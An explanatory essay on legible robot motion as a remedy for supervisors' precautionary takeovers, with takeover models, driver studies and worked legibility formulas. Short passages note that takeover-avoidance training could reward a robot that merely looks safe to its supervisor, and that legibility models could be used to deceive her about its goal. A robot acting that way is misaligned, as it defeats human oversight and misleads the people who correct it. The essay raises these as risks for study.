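# Legible and Predictable Robot Behavior as a Remedy for Takeovers Caused by Uncertainty

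## Supervised robots, takeovers and readable behavior

Robots that work near people often have a supervisor who can take control, such as someone riding in a self-driving car, standing beside a robot arm in a factory or following a fleet of delivery robots on a screen. Supervisors sometimes take over because the robot is about to fail, and sometimes only because they can't tell what it will do next. Research on legible and predictable behavior studies how a robot can move so that people watching can tell what it is about to do. One hope is that supervisors will then be less likely to interrupt a robot that is doing well.

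Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a cup from a kitchen counter, where a glass jar stands a hand's breadth to the cup's left. The arm starts some distance back, midway between the two, so for the first half of the reach its hand moves roughly toward both. A woman stands beside the counter with her hand close to the arm. She should leave the arm alone if it is going for the cup, but if it is going for the jar, or will clip the jar on its way past, she has about a second to grab the arm.

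### Supervisors and takeovers

A supervisor watches a robot act and can take control of it or stop it. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Gruenefeld et al., 2023), a review of the ways robots announce their movements, calls this role the observer and distinguishes it from three others. A collaborator shares the task with the robot, for instance by taking an object from its gripper. A coworker does a different job in the same space, and a bystander happens to be nearby. The observer has little to do most of the time but must judge, early enough to intervene, whether the robot is working as it should.

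The arm chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, which is usually a trained neural network. Such a network can map raw inputs such as camera images directly to actions. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can examine what such a network would do in every possible situation. The supervisor therefore relies on a mental model, her belief about what the robot will do in a given situation. She builds it from what she has seen the arm do and adjusts it to what the arm is doing now.

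A takeover is any act by which the supervisor overrides or stops the robot. She might push the arm toward the cup, steer it with a joystick or hit an emergency stop. Researchers also call takeovers interventions or corrections, or disengagements when the robot is a car. These acts differ in how much a robot could learn from them. A push shows where the hand should go. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) note in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that a stop button indicates that a behavior should not continue, but not what should happen instead.

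Whether she was right to step in depends on what the arm would have done without her. A necessary takeover prevents a real failure, as when the hand was on course for the jar and she caught it. A takeover is precautionary if the arm would have lifted the cup and touched nothing else. A missed takeover is a failure that she could have prevented but did not, such as the jar breaking on the floor. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, call precautionary takeovers "false positives", and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, refer to unnecessary and missed corrections.

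Once she has grabbed the arm, nobody can see what the robot would have done. Wang and colleagues could sort the takeovers in their experiment cleanly because they had scripted where the robot would put each object. Outside a laboratory, someone has to reconstruct the rest of the reach from a log of the planned motion or from a simulation, and some cases will stay doubtful. An arm that would have passed a centimeter from the jar without touching it succeeds if the standard is avoiding contact, but not if the standard also includes not frightening everyone in the kitchen needlessly.

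A precautionary takeover is not necessarily a mistake by the supervisor. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop, compared with a plastic one. The robot is equally likely to hit either jar, but hitting the glass one would do more damage, so a sensible supervisor will step in on a weaker suspicion. She has to guess what the robot will do, because if she waits to see its next movement, it may be too late to stop it. Telling her to be less nervous would reduce precautionary takeovers but increase the number of broken jars. Giving her better grounds for her guess is more promising.

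### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that predictability and legibility are different properties of a motion and that they often conflict. A motion is predictable if it matches what people expect, and legible if it makes the robot's intentions clear. The difference becomes apparent when two objects stand close together. Roboticists had often overlooked it, and many had assumed that predictable motion would also be legible.

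If the woman at the counter already knows that the arm is going for the cup, she will probably expect a straight reach. A straight reach is then predictable, meaning that it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. If she does not know the goal, a straight reach helps her very little, because its first half looks almost exactly like the first half of a straight reach for the jar. She can tell much sooner if the hand swings out to the right, away from the jar, before closing in on the cup. This exaggerated curve is legible, meaning that an observer who does not know the robot's goal can infer it early and correctly. A robot can compute such a curve if it has an observer model, a mathematical account of how people guess goals from movement.

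Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, describe predictability as an inference from a known goal to the action, and legibility as an inference from an observed action to the goal. They compare the two with handwriting. A diary in someone's everyday scrawl is predictable because it is what their friends would expect to find there. When people write for someone else, they form their letters more carefully, which makes the writing easier to read but less like their usual hand. The two properties conflict only when the goal could be confused with something else. Without the jar on the counter, the straight reach has only one likely explanation, so it is both legible and predictable. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) still uses the distinction in much the same form.

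A supervisor fits neither of these descriptions exactly, because she knows what the arm should fetch but not whether the arm is going for that object. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues were in this position. They knew that each shape belonged in the hole of its own color, but the robot sometimes headed for another hole or missed the holes altogether. A supervisor expects a straight reach if all is well, but a straight reach is slow to reveal an error. The curve would settle her doubt sooner, but if she expects a straight line, she may mistake the swing to the right for a malfunction and grab the arm. So evidence that legible motion helps people who do not know the goal does not by itself show that it helps supervisors.

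In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) use a related term for whole plans. They call a plan explicable when it is close to the one the supervisor would expect, given her beliefs about the robot and the task. An arm that carried the jar to the far end of the counter before taking the cup might puzzle her even if each movement was clear.

### What the supervisor may be unsure of

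The woman at the counter can be uncertain about the robot in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

She may be unsure of the goal, and not know whether the hand is going for the cup or the jar.

The supervisor may also be quite sure that the robot is reaching for the cup but doubt that it has noticed the glass jar, since many depth cameras have trouble detecting clear glass. In McPherson and colleagues' account of supervision, robots can avoid any obstacle they detect but may fail to detect one, and then the supervisor has to act. This is hard for her because a robot that has detected an obstacle and will turn at the last moment looks, until then, just like one that has detected nothing.

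The arm may also have the right goal and a correct picture of the counter but be unable to carry out the motion, perhaps because the cup is too heavy or the elbow swings wider than the hand. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, treat what a robot is trying to do and why it cannot do it as separate pieces of information. In their example of a cup that is too heavy, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, imitating the lift it cannot perform, so that an onlooker can infer both the task and the obstacle.

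Pascher and colleagues classify robots' signals in a way that roughly matches these doubts. One class covers intended movement, and another covers the robot's state, which includes its own condition and what it has detected around it.

Legible motion directly addresses doubt about the robot's goal, but it addresses the supervisor's other doubts only incidentally. To bend the arm's path away from the jar because someone might mistake the jar for the goal, a planner must have the jar on its list of possible goals, so the curve is some evidence that the robot has registered it. A puddle on the counter isn't on that list, so the arm could reach clearly for the cup and still drag a cable through the water. The supervisor also learns little about the strength of the grip from a clear approach.

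The idea is harder to test because the curve that reveals the goal also carries the hand farther from the glass. If the supervisor leaves the arm alone, she may have understood sooner where it was going, or she may have preferred the extra distance. Placing a lit candle to the right of the cup would separate the two effects. The same swing to the right would reveal the goal just as clearly, but it would bring the hand closer to the flame, so she might grab the arm even though she knew what it was reaching for.

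### What a precautionary takeover costs

A needless takeover of one robot arm wastes a few seconds. Needless takeovers matter more when one person supervises several robots, which is much of the point of making them autonomous. McPherson and colleagues start from that case, where the supervisor's attention is scarce and each false alarm uses some of it. The stakes are higher in surgery. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studies robots that ask an expert to step in. It counts an unnecessary request as a possible cause of failure, because something may go wrong with another patient or robot while the expert responds. It still treats failures in which the robot needed help and did not ask as the most worrying.

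An emergency stop also interrupts the work. The cup stays where it was, and somebody has to restart the arm. If this happens often enough, the owner has to employ a person to operate a robot that was bought to work autonomously. Huang and colleagues describe this as the result of too little trust, which leads people to intervene unnecessarily and never benefit from what the robot can do. When supervisors trust the robot too much, they don't intervene when they should, and the jar breaks.

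A precautionary takeover can also do harm afterwards, because many robots now learn from the people who supervise them. Takeovers are attractive as training data because, as Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Q-OIL*, they arise without anyone arranging a lesson, whenever a robot gets stuck or makes a mistake in front of someone able to correct it. Wang and colleagues describe one common way to interpret them, which labels corrected behavior as incorrect and treats uncorrected behavior as endorsed. Under this interpretation, if a nervous supervisor cuts short a good reach for the cup, it enters the training data as a bad one. The reach that broke the jar while she was looking out of the window is recorded as good, unless someone records the breakage separately. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends separate records for a related reason, which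 is that a single intervention can otherwise count at once as safety, as training data and as evidence of autonomy.

### Two questions

The case for readable behavior as a remedy assumes that supervisors take over because they cannot tell what the robot is about to do. Even if that is true, readable behavior may not reduce precautionary takeovers. In the kitchen example, the supervisor may know where the hand is going and still stop it because she doubts that the robot has noticed the jar, or she may misread the curve. The total number of takeovers is also the wrong measure, since a supervisor should stop an arm that heads legibly for the jar, and should do so sooner than before. The remedy succeeds if there are fewer precautionary takeovers and no more missed ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly warns that a fall in interventions need not be an improvement if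 failures increase.

The other question is whether training a policy on takeovers rewards behavior that only looks safe. A simple method is takeover avoidance, which tries to make takeovers rare, usually by penalizing the policy for each one. The penalty then depends on the danger the supervisor perceives, which may or may not be real. Pronovost and colleagues point out that many behaviors can avoid interventions and still be poor. For example, an arm that never leaves its resting position will not provoke a takeover, but it will not fetch a cup. That failure is easy to spot. It would be harder to notice an arm that moved its hand in slow, reassuring curves while its elbow drifted toward the jar on the side the supervisor could not see. This would lower the risk she perceives without lowering the real risk.

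Readable behavior is not a complete remedy. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the mental models that help a robot conform to people's expectations can also be used for obfuscation and deception. A robot that can compute a motion that correctly shows a supervisor it is going for the cup has most of what it needs to mislead her into thinking so when it has another goal.

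## How a supervisor decides to take over

A supervisor has to decide whether to grab the robot's arm before seeing what it does next. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of this decision, MILE, lets a robot learn both from when people step in and from when they don't. It is useful here because it includes the supervisor's guess about the robot's next action, which readable motion is meant to improve.

### The MILE model

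The supervisor starts from her mental model, which gives a probability to each thing the arm might do next. Each possible action has a value, meaning how well the task will turn out if the arm does that now. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected value of leaving the arm alone. She compares this with the value of what she would do herself if she had the controls. Korkmaz and Bıyık treat her as a capable but imperfect expert, so their full formula averages over several actions she might choose. If there is only one thing she would do, it reduces to:

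P(takeover) = Φ(value of her own action − expected value of the robot's predicted action − c)

The number c represents the effort of taking over. If the supervisor has to cross the room to reach the arm, c is high, and she will take over only when she expects to do much better than the robot. If c is zero, she may intervene continually.

Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve centered on zero that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The formula gives a probability because people are inconsistent. The same woman watching the same reach on two mornings might grab the arm on only one of them.

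### The cup and the jar in numbers

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, the outcome is worth 0 if either the woman or the arm steers the hand safely to the cup. Hitting the jar is worth −10, and c is 2. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the arm will hit the jar, the expected value of leaving the arm alone is −3. The formula gives Φ(0 + 3 − 2) = Φ(1), so she takes over with a probability of 0.84.

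If the hand swings out to the right, away from the jar, her estimate falls to 5%. The expected value of leaving the arm alone rises to −0.5, and the probability of a takeover is Φ(0 + 0.5 − 2) = Φ(−1.5), or about 0.07. If instead the arm is heading for the jar and its motion clearly shows this, her estimate rises to nearly 100%. The probability is then almost Φ(8), so a takeover is all but certain.

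Suppose her 30% estimate is accurate, so that 30 of every 100 reaches would hit the jar, and the arm always moves ambiguously. She would take over about 84 times per 100 reaches. About 59 of those takeovers would be precautionary and 25 necessary, and she would miss 5 collisions. If she could always tell for certain from the arm's motion how a reach would end, she would make about 2 precautionary takeovers and catch all 30 collisions.

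That is the best case, and it depends on what makes up her 30% risk estimate. If 25 points are doubt about the goal and 5 are doubt about whether the arm will clip the jar on its way to the cup, learning the goal can lower her estimate to about 5%. If the proportions are reversed, she still sees a 25% risk once she is sure the arm is reaching for the cup, and she would take over in more than two-thirds of such reaches (Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69).

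The probability of a takeover also depends on the stakes and the effort of intervening. If knocking over a plastic jar is a loss of only 3, a 30% risk gives Φ(−1.1), or 0.14, even without legible motion. If the jar is glass but her hand is already resting on the arm, so that c is only 0.5, even a 5% risk gives Φ(0), or 0.5. Legible motion would have to remove nearly all of her doubt before she left the arm alone.

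Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a small robot arm trying to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. They first watched three attempts to learn what the robot could do, and could then take over with a game controller at any time. They intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted when they would intervene better than a neural network trained on earlier takeovers, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. This gives some support to the formula as a whole, but the researchers did not vary what people believed the robot would do, so it does not show that those beliefs caused the takeovers. They also set c separately for each task, from 3 to 150, and adjusted the width of the bell curve to match. The 0.84 in the kitchen example therefore indicates the direction of the effect and should not be taken as a forecast.

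The model also assumes that the supervisor's mental model is accurate, and it considers only the current state, so it cannot represent a person who revises her guess as she watches the hand move. Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest that future versions could include this through Bayesian updating, which adjusts a belief as evidence comes in. Legible motion would have its effect during this updating. The fall from 30% to 5% in the example is therefore an input to the model, which does not show whether a real curve would produce it.

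### When uncertainty itself has a price

The formula uses expected value, so a 20% chance of losing 10 counts the same as a certain loss of 2. Taking over is also a certain loss of 2, so the woman is indifferent and steps in half the time. If she were risk-averse, she would prefer the certain loss to a gamble with the same average. She would then step in more than half the time, and the uncertainty itself would cause the extra takeovers.

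For such a person, legible motion would help by making a collision seem less likely and the outcome less uncertain. But she would also be harder to reassure. People often react to small probabilities as if they were larger. If she responds to a 5% risk as though it were 15%, the formula gives Φ(−0.5), or 0.31, instead of 0.07.

Some evidence suggests that people make choices around robots this way. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared an expected-value model with cumulative prospect theory, a behavioral economics model in which people can misjudge probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Thirty people imagined driving a rental car toward a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop, even when the light would turn red only 5% of the time and accelerating would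 cost less on average. Prospect theory predicted their choices better than the expected-value model in that case, and the two did about equally well when the light usually turned red.

In another experiment by the same group, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Participants in the laboratory built the stable tower in 75% of trials, giving up an average of one point for certainty. When one option in the driving task was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time. Risk aversion of this strength would affect close decisions but not obvious ones. None of these choices was a takeover, so applying the result to supervisors is an assumption.

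Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, studied people in physical contact with a robot, a situation closer to the woman's. In a pilot study, they analyzed how much force people applied when a disturbance was more or less likely. Some participants adjusted their effort to the probability, while others always compensated, however unlikely the disturbance was. A supervisor like those in the second group would hardly respond to a fall in probability from 30% to 5%, so a legible curve that fully reassures one person might have no effect on another.

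### Takeovers by people who know the goal

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied actual takeovers in experiments where the robot's goal was not in doubt. A robot cleared a table that held three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Participants saw which object it was moving toward and then chose whether to pick up that object themselves. If they let the robot continue and it succeeded, the team earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team lost no points if the robot dropped a bottle, 4 if it dropped the can and 9 if it broke the glass. If the participant took over, the team scored 0 for that object.

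On expected value alone, a participant should let the robot take the glass only if she thinks it will succeed more than 75% of the time. The threshold for the can is two-thirds, and she never has a reason to step in for a bottle. In line with these thresholds, the 222 participants whose choices the researchers used to fit their model intervened most often for the glass and least often for the bottles. They also intervened less as their trust grew.

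Chen and colleagues then compared a robot that started with the glass with one that moved the bottles first and the glass last. Neither robot failed, so every takeover was precautionary. Starting with the bottles reduced interventions on the glass by 31% among 201 people online and by 71% among 20 people in a room with the robot. It let people see that the robot could hold things, without making the robot's goal any clearer. One of the four questions in the trust score is about how far the robot's behavior can be predicted from moment to moment, so the score partly measures predictability. Even so, people were mostly unsure whether the robot could achieve a goal that was already clear to them.

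The difficulty of the task and the supervisor's other work also affect the decision. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) fits a similar model to people who supervised a mobile robot arm while doing a separate tracking task. They almost always let the robot collect easy objects on its own, however much they trusted it. They relied on it less for harder objects, but more so if they trusted it or were absorbed in the tracking task, perhaps because absorbed supervisors paid less attention to the robot. Takeovers can therefore become less frequent because the supervisor is busier, even if trust has not changed.

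Precautionary takeovers can also sustain the doubt that causes them. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), supervisors of a robot collecting groceries could interrupt before it tried to pick something up. The paper's model counts each interruption as a bad experience with the robot, on the grounds that the person believed it would fail. But a supervisor who always steps in to move a wine glass herself doesn't learn that the robot could have carried it.

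### Takeovers after stalled progress

In the MILE model, the supervisor reacts to what she expects the robot to do next. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people reacted to something slower. Eight participants who had experience remote-controlling robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a reference policy that could do each task well and used it to calculate V*, the value of a situation, which is higher when fewer steps remain before success.

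If people were responding to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have been worse at the moments of takeover. Compared with the best available action, they were about as good as at other times. The difference lay in the steps leading up to the takeover, during which V* had leveled off or fallen. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a rule:

P(takeover at step t) = α if V\*(s at t) − V\*(s at t − k) < δ, and β otherwise

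Here s is the situation, k is how many steps the supervisor looks back, and δ is the least progress she will tolerate over those steps. If the robot falls short of δ, she takes over with probability α; otherwise, she takes over with the lower probability β. The researchers tried values of k from 1 to 32 and kept one setting for all people and tasks.

On held-out test data, the rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the moments when participants took over, and 17.5% of its takeover predictions were correct. A rule based on the quality of the robot's latest action caught 45%, and 11% of its predictions were correct. Random guessing at the participants' average takeover rate scored 8% on both measures. Stalled progress is therefore the better cue, but it leaves most of the timing unexplained.

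This comparison did not include the MILE formula itself, with its mental model and penalty for effort, so it is evidence against the assumption that only the current moment matters, but not against the rest of the formula. A robot that has been stuck for five seconds will probably still be stuck in the sixth, and a supervisor who updates her beliefs would expect less of it. The MILE formula could then account for stalling through the expected value of the robot's next action. The setting also encouraged attention to progress. Participants were helping a robot to learn and had nothing fragile to protect. The researchers describe them as stepping in when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. People guarding a glass jar might react more quickly to a single movement.

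Under the progress rule, legible motion can make a takeover more likely. Suppose k is ten steps, and in that time a straight reach brings the hand ten steps nearer to the cup, while an exaggerated curve brings it only six steps nearer because part of the movement goes sideways. If six steps fall short of δ, the chance of a takeover rises from β to α, even though the curve has made the goal clearer. A reach that is merely slower can fall short of δ in the same way.

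The penalty is also greatest early in the task. V* discounts distant success, so the same progress changes it less when the goal is far away. With a discount of 1% per step, moving from 100 steps away to 90 raises V* by about 0.04, while moving from 20 to 10 raises it by about 0.09. Much of the exaggeration in legible motion comes early, when an observer still needs help telling the goals apart.

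The MILE formula and the progress rule therefore give opposite predictions for the same curve. Which is right may depend on how the supervisor interprets the sideways swing. V* measures actual progress, but a supervisor who takes the swing as a sign that the arm is reaching for the cup may feel that it is making progress.

### Experienced and inexperienced supervisors

How long people tolerate a stuck robot depends on how well they know it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. In each system, the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could step in once per system by marking a point for the robot to drive to.

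The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot "sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time." The researchers then simulated what happened after each intervention. The robot explored more new ground after help from intermediate or experienced participants than alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel system, the robot did better without help.

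The novices could see the robot's planned path on the screen, but they lacked a sense of whether it would free itself. They do not seem to have stepped in hesitantly, since they rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on a ten-point scale, against 6.8 for the experienced group. These results are tentative because only five participants were experienced. The analysis also appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

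### Why drivers take over

Drivers who use driver assistance supervise a robot every day. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent test cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting. The cars chose their own speed, slowing for bends, speed limits and vehicles ahead, while the driver steered. After each intervention, the driver recorded a spoken explanation. The final dataset covers 17 drivers and 3,335 interventions, or about one every 1.7 minutes.

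With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions came from personal preference. The largest group was speed changes on a straight road, where most often the driver set the speed slightly above the legal limit. These drivers knew the car would obey the limit, but they wanted to go faster. Another 27.7% occurred in traffic the system could not handle, such as at red lights, where the driver had to brake because the car would not. A further 12.3% corrected wrong information, for example when the sensors had missed a vehicle ahead. A follow-up from Porsche, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), calls interventions voluntary when the system's design does not require them, and aims to learn from them what the driver wants.

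The study probably understates how much drivers doubt what the car will do. Schwager and colleagues chose drivers who already knew the system, because newcomers had used it more cautiously in earlier tests. They also had no category for drivers who intervened because they were unsure. About a third of the preference interventions around bends, turns and roundabouts slowed the car down, and some of those drivers may have doubted that it would brake in time. However, the study counted a change to the set speed as an intervention, which is much milder than taking control.

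Doubt about intent is easier to find in Nordhoff's (2024) interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of its Full Self-Driving software, reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. One driver described sitting at a left turn across oncoming traffic, foot above the brake, "waiting for it to decide what it's going to do." Another recalled a passenger saying of a takeover that the car "would have turned, but it looked scary." Nordhoff notes that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody can know whether the car would have crashed.

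People in the same interviews also gave many reasons for switching the system off that were unrelated to uncertainty, such as enjoying driving, being in a hurry, or being embarrassed by how the car behaved in front of others. In the survey *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76% of respondents reported disengaging partial automation when they did not trust it, and 68% when driving was fun. Neither source shows how common each reason is on the road, because Nordhoff counted mentions in interviews and the survey asked about habits.

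Vehicle logs record drivers' actions but not their reasons. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They excluded unclear cases and those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, leaving 6,206. For cars gaining on a vehicle ahead, they modeled how people brake after taking over, then checked whether the assisted car had been closing the gap faster than a person would have.

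Wang and Zhou compared how an automated car approached with how a model of human driving would, measuring the approach as closing speed divided by the remaining gap. For each 0.01 per second by which the car exceeded the human model, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%, after allowing for how urgent the situation already was. That fits the idea that drivers step in when a car departs from what they expect. But adding this measure barely improved the prediction of takeovers, raising a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect from 0.756 to 0.765. A car that brakes later than a person would is also more dangerous, so drivers may be reacting partly to the danger. Wang and Zhou also caution that their measure does not capture what any particular driver expects.

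### Which takeovers doubt about intent can explain

Doubt about the robot's goal can explain a takeover when the supervisor sees more than one possible goal, one of them would have bad consequences, and she must act before the robot's movement shows which goal it is pursuing. The arm between the cup and the jar is one example, and the Tesla waiting to turn left is another. Newcomers probably face this situation more often than people who have watched the same robot for months.

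Uncertainty about what a robot will do cannot explain why people stopped a robot from lifting a wine glass that it was visibly reaching for, or why novices rescued a robot whose planned path was on the screen. Those supervisors needed evidence of what the robot could do. It also cannot explain why a driver overrides the speed limit. Clearer behavior might make some of these takeovers happen earlier, since a driver who learns early that the car will go through a roundabout slowly can press the accelerator sooner.

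Takeovers after stalled progress are harder to classify. When the hand hovers between the cup and the jar, its goal is unclear and it is also making no progress. A log of the takeover would look the same whichever of these made the woman act. Telling the two causes apart would require asking her, at that moment, what she thought the arm was about to do. None of these studies did this, so they don't show what share of precautionary takeovers comes from doubt about intent.

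## How a robot computes legible and predictable motion

In the kitchen example, the supervisor's estimate of the chance of a collision fell from 30% to 5% when the hand swung to the right. To choose such a swing, a robot has to predict how its movement will change what she believes. Many planners make this prediction with the observer model that Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2013, or a variation on it. Dragan and Srinivasa set out the model in full in 2014.

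### Expecting an efficient path

The model assumes that people expect a robot to reach its goal efficiently. A cost function, C, defines what counts as efficient. It gives every path, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), a number that is lower for more efficient paths. The cost could simply be the path's length. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly used the squared speed of the hand, added up over the whole movement, which is also lowest for a straight reach. Predictability falls as the cost rises:

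Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Here exp(−C) means e (about 2.72) raised to the power −C. Each extra unit of cost therefore divides a path's predictability by about 2.7, so the most predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest cost.

### Inferring the goal from part of a path

To infer an unknown goal from a movement, the model uses Bayes' rule, under which a goal becomes more probable the better it explains what the observer has seen and the likelier it seemed beforehand. How well a goal explains the path so far depends on what share of all the paths to that goal begin in the same way, with cheap paths counting for more. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the cheapest one stand in for the rest. This gives:

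P(G | path so far) = exp(−[C(path so far) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)]) × P(G) / Z

G is one of the possible goals, S is where the hand started and Q is where it is now. V(Q→G) and V(S→G) are the costs of the best paths to G from Q and from S. P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G before the hand moved. Dividing by Z, the total of the same expression for all possible goals, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The part in square brackets measures the extra cost of reaching G by way of the path so far instead of going there directly.

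Suppose the cup and the jar are 10 cm apart and the hand starts 40 cm back, midway between them. The cost is path length in centimeters, and the observer at first considers the two goals equally likely. When the hand has moved 10 cm forward on a straight reach for the cup, it has moved only 1.25 cm sideways. This path adds nothing to the shortest route to the cup, but it adds 0.41 cm to the shortest route to the jar. Since exp(0) is 1 and exp(−0.41) is 0.66, the observer's probability that the robot is reaching for the cup is 1/(1 + 0.66), or 0.60.

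On a curved reach, the hand might be 8 cm to the right by then. This adds 2.65 cm to the path to the cup and 5.19 cm to the path to the jar. The exponentials are 0.071 and 0.0056, so the probability of the cup is 0.071/(0.071 + 0.0056), or 0.93. The curve is inefficient for both goals, but so much worse for the jar that the observer can nearly rule it out. The detour also makes the whole path about 14 times less predictable than the direct one, even if the hand goes straight to the cup from there.

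The probabilities also depend on how much attention the observer pays to a small detour. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) divides the cost by a number, λ, that represents inattention. If λ is 4 instead of 1, the probability of the cup drops to 0.65 for the curve and 0.53 for the straight reach. For a completely distracted observer, both would be 0.5.

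### The legibility score

Since the supervisor needs to know the goal early, the legibility score is an average of the probability given to the right goal, with more weight on the beginning of the movement:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G\* is the robot's actual goal, and both integrals run over the whole movement, from time 0 to time T. The weight f(t) is usually T − t, the time remaining. The table approximates the score for the two reaches using four moments from each, assuming that the hand moves forward at a steady rate and that the curved reach heads straight for the cup after the first 10 cm.

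| Distance forward | Weight | Probability of the cup, straight reach | Probability of the cup, curved reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 cm | 3 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 20 cm | 2 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 30 cm | 1 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Weighted average | | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The score counts only the probability that the observer gives to the robot's actual goal. If the robot wants the cup, a movement that quickly convinces her the robot is going for the jar scores near zero, however confident she is. A high score therefore means that, according to the model, she is confident about the correct goal. This holds only if G\* is the robot's actual goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a decoy to mislead hostile observers.

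### Exaggeration and the trust region

To find a legible path, the planner starts with the most predictable one and divides it into points. It calculates which way to shift each point to raise the legibility score fastest, moves each one a little in that direction, and repeats. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that this produces exaggerated curves like those that animators draw, although nothing in the program describes exaggeration. The curves are larger when the possible goals are close together.

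Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with two goals and their cost function, the process has no natural end because pushing the path farther to the side always raises the score. This happens because the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal. It cancels when the formula for the observer's guess divides by Z, which leaves only the difference between the detours. In the kitchen, a hand that swung a meter to the right would score higher than one that swung 20 cm. Yammanuru and colleagues used a different optimizer, and their paths also grew more extreme the longer it ran.

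A person watching the arm swing out by a meter would probably conclude that it was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the planner raise legibility only while the cost of the path stays below a limit:

C[ξ] ≤ β

They call the paths that meet this condition a trust region, because the observer model can be trusted only for movements that are not too strange. Once a path reaches the limit, the planner can still change its shape but cannot increase its cost.

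To find a good value for the limit β, they showed slow videos of a dot moving toward one of two goals to 320 people online and kept 297 responses. Each person saw one of seven paths, from a straight line to one with a limit of 320, and stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right one scored more the earlier it came. Every path with a limit of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the straight line, and the average score was highest at 40.

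The score did not fall significantly either, which surprised the researchers. With the largest curves, people had either answered almost at once or waited until the end, so the score showed little about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people watched exactly half of a path and then answered. They were right more often, and more confident, with a limit of 40 than with a straight path or a limit of 320. At 320 they were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal. A supervisor who thought this about a real arm would have a good reason to stop it.

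### How well people inferred the goal

The main test of the two formulas involved 432 people online. Dragan and Srinivasa made one predictable and one legible video for each of three characters: a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human whose head was out of the frame. In each video, the character reached for one of two objects that stood close together.

Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, then rated how well each video matched it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher on average. Other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video when they thought they had worked it out. Their guesses scored 6.75 for speed and accuracy with the legible path and 5.73 with the predictable one. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the choice of path explained only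 about 2% of the variation in responses.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Legible Shared Autonomy*. Participants steered a dot toward one of two goals with a game controller while the computer guessed which goal they wanted and helped them reach it. Like a supervisor, they knew what the machine should do but not whether it was trying to do it. The computer chose each movement based on how far it advanced toward the inferred goal and how much better it fitted that goal than the most likely alternative.

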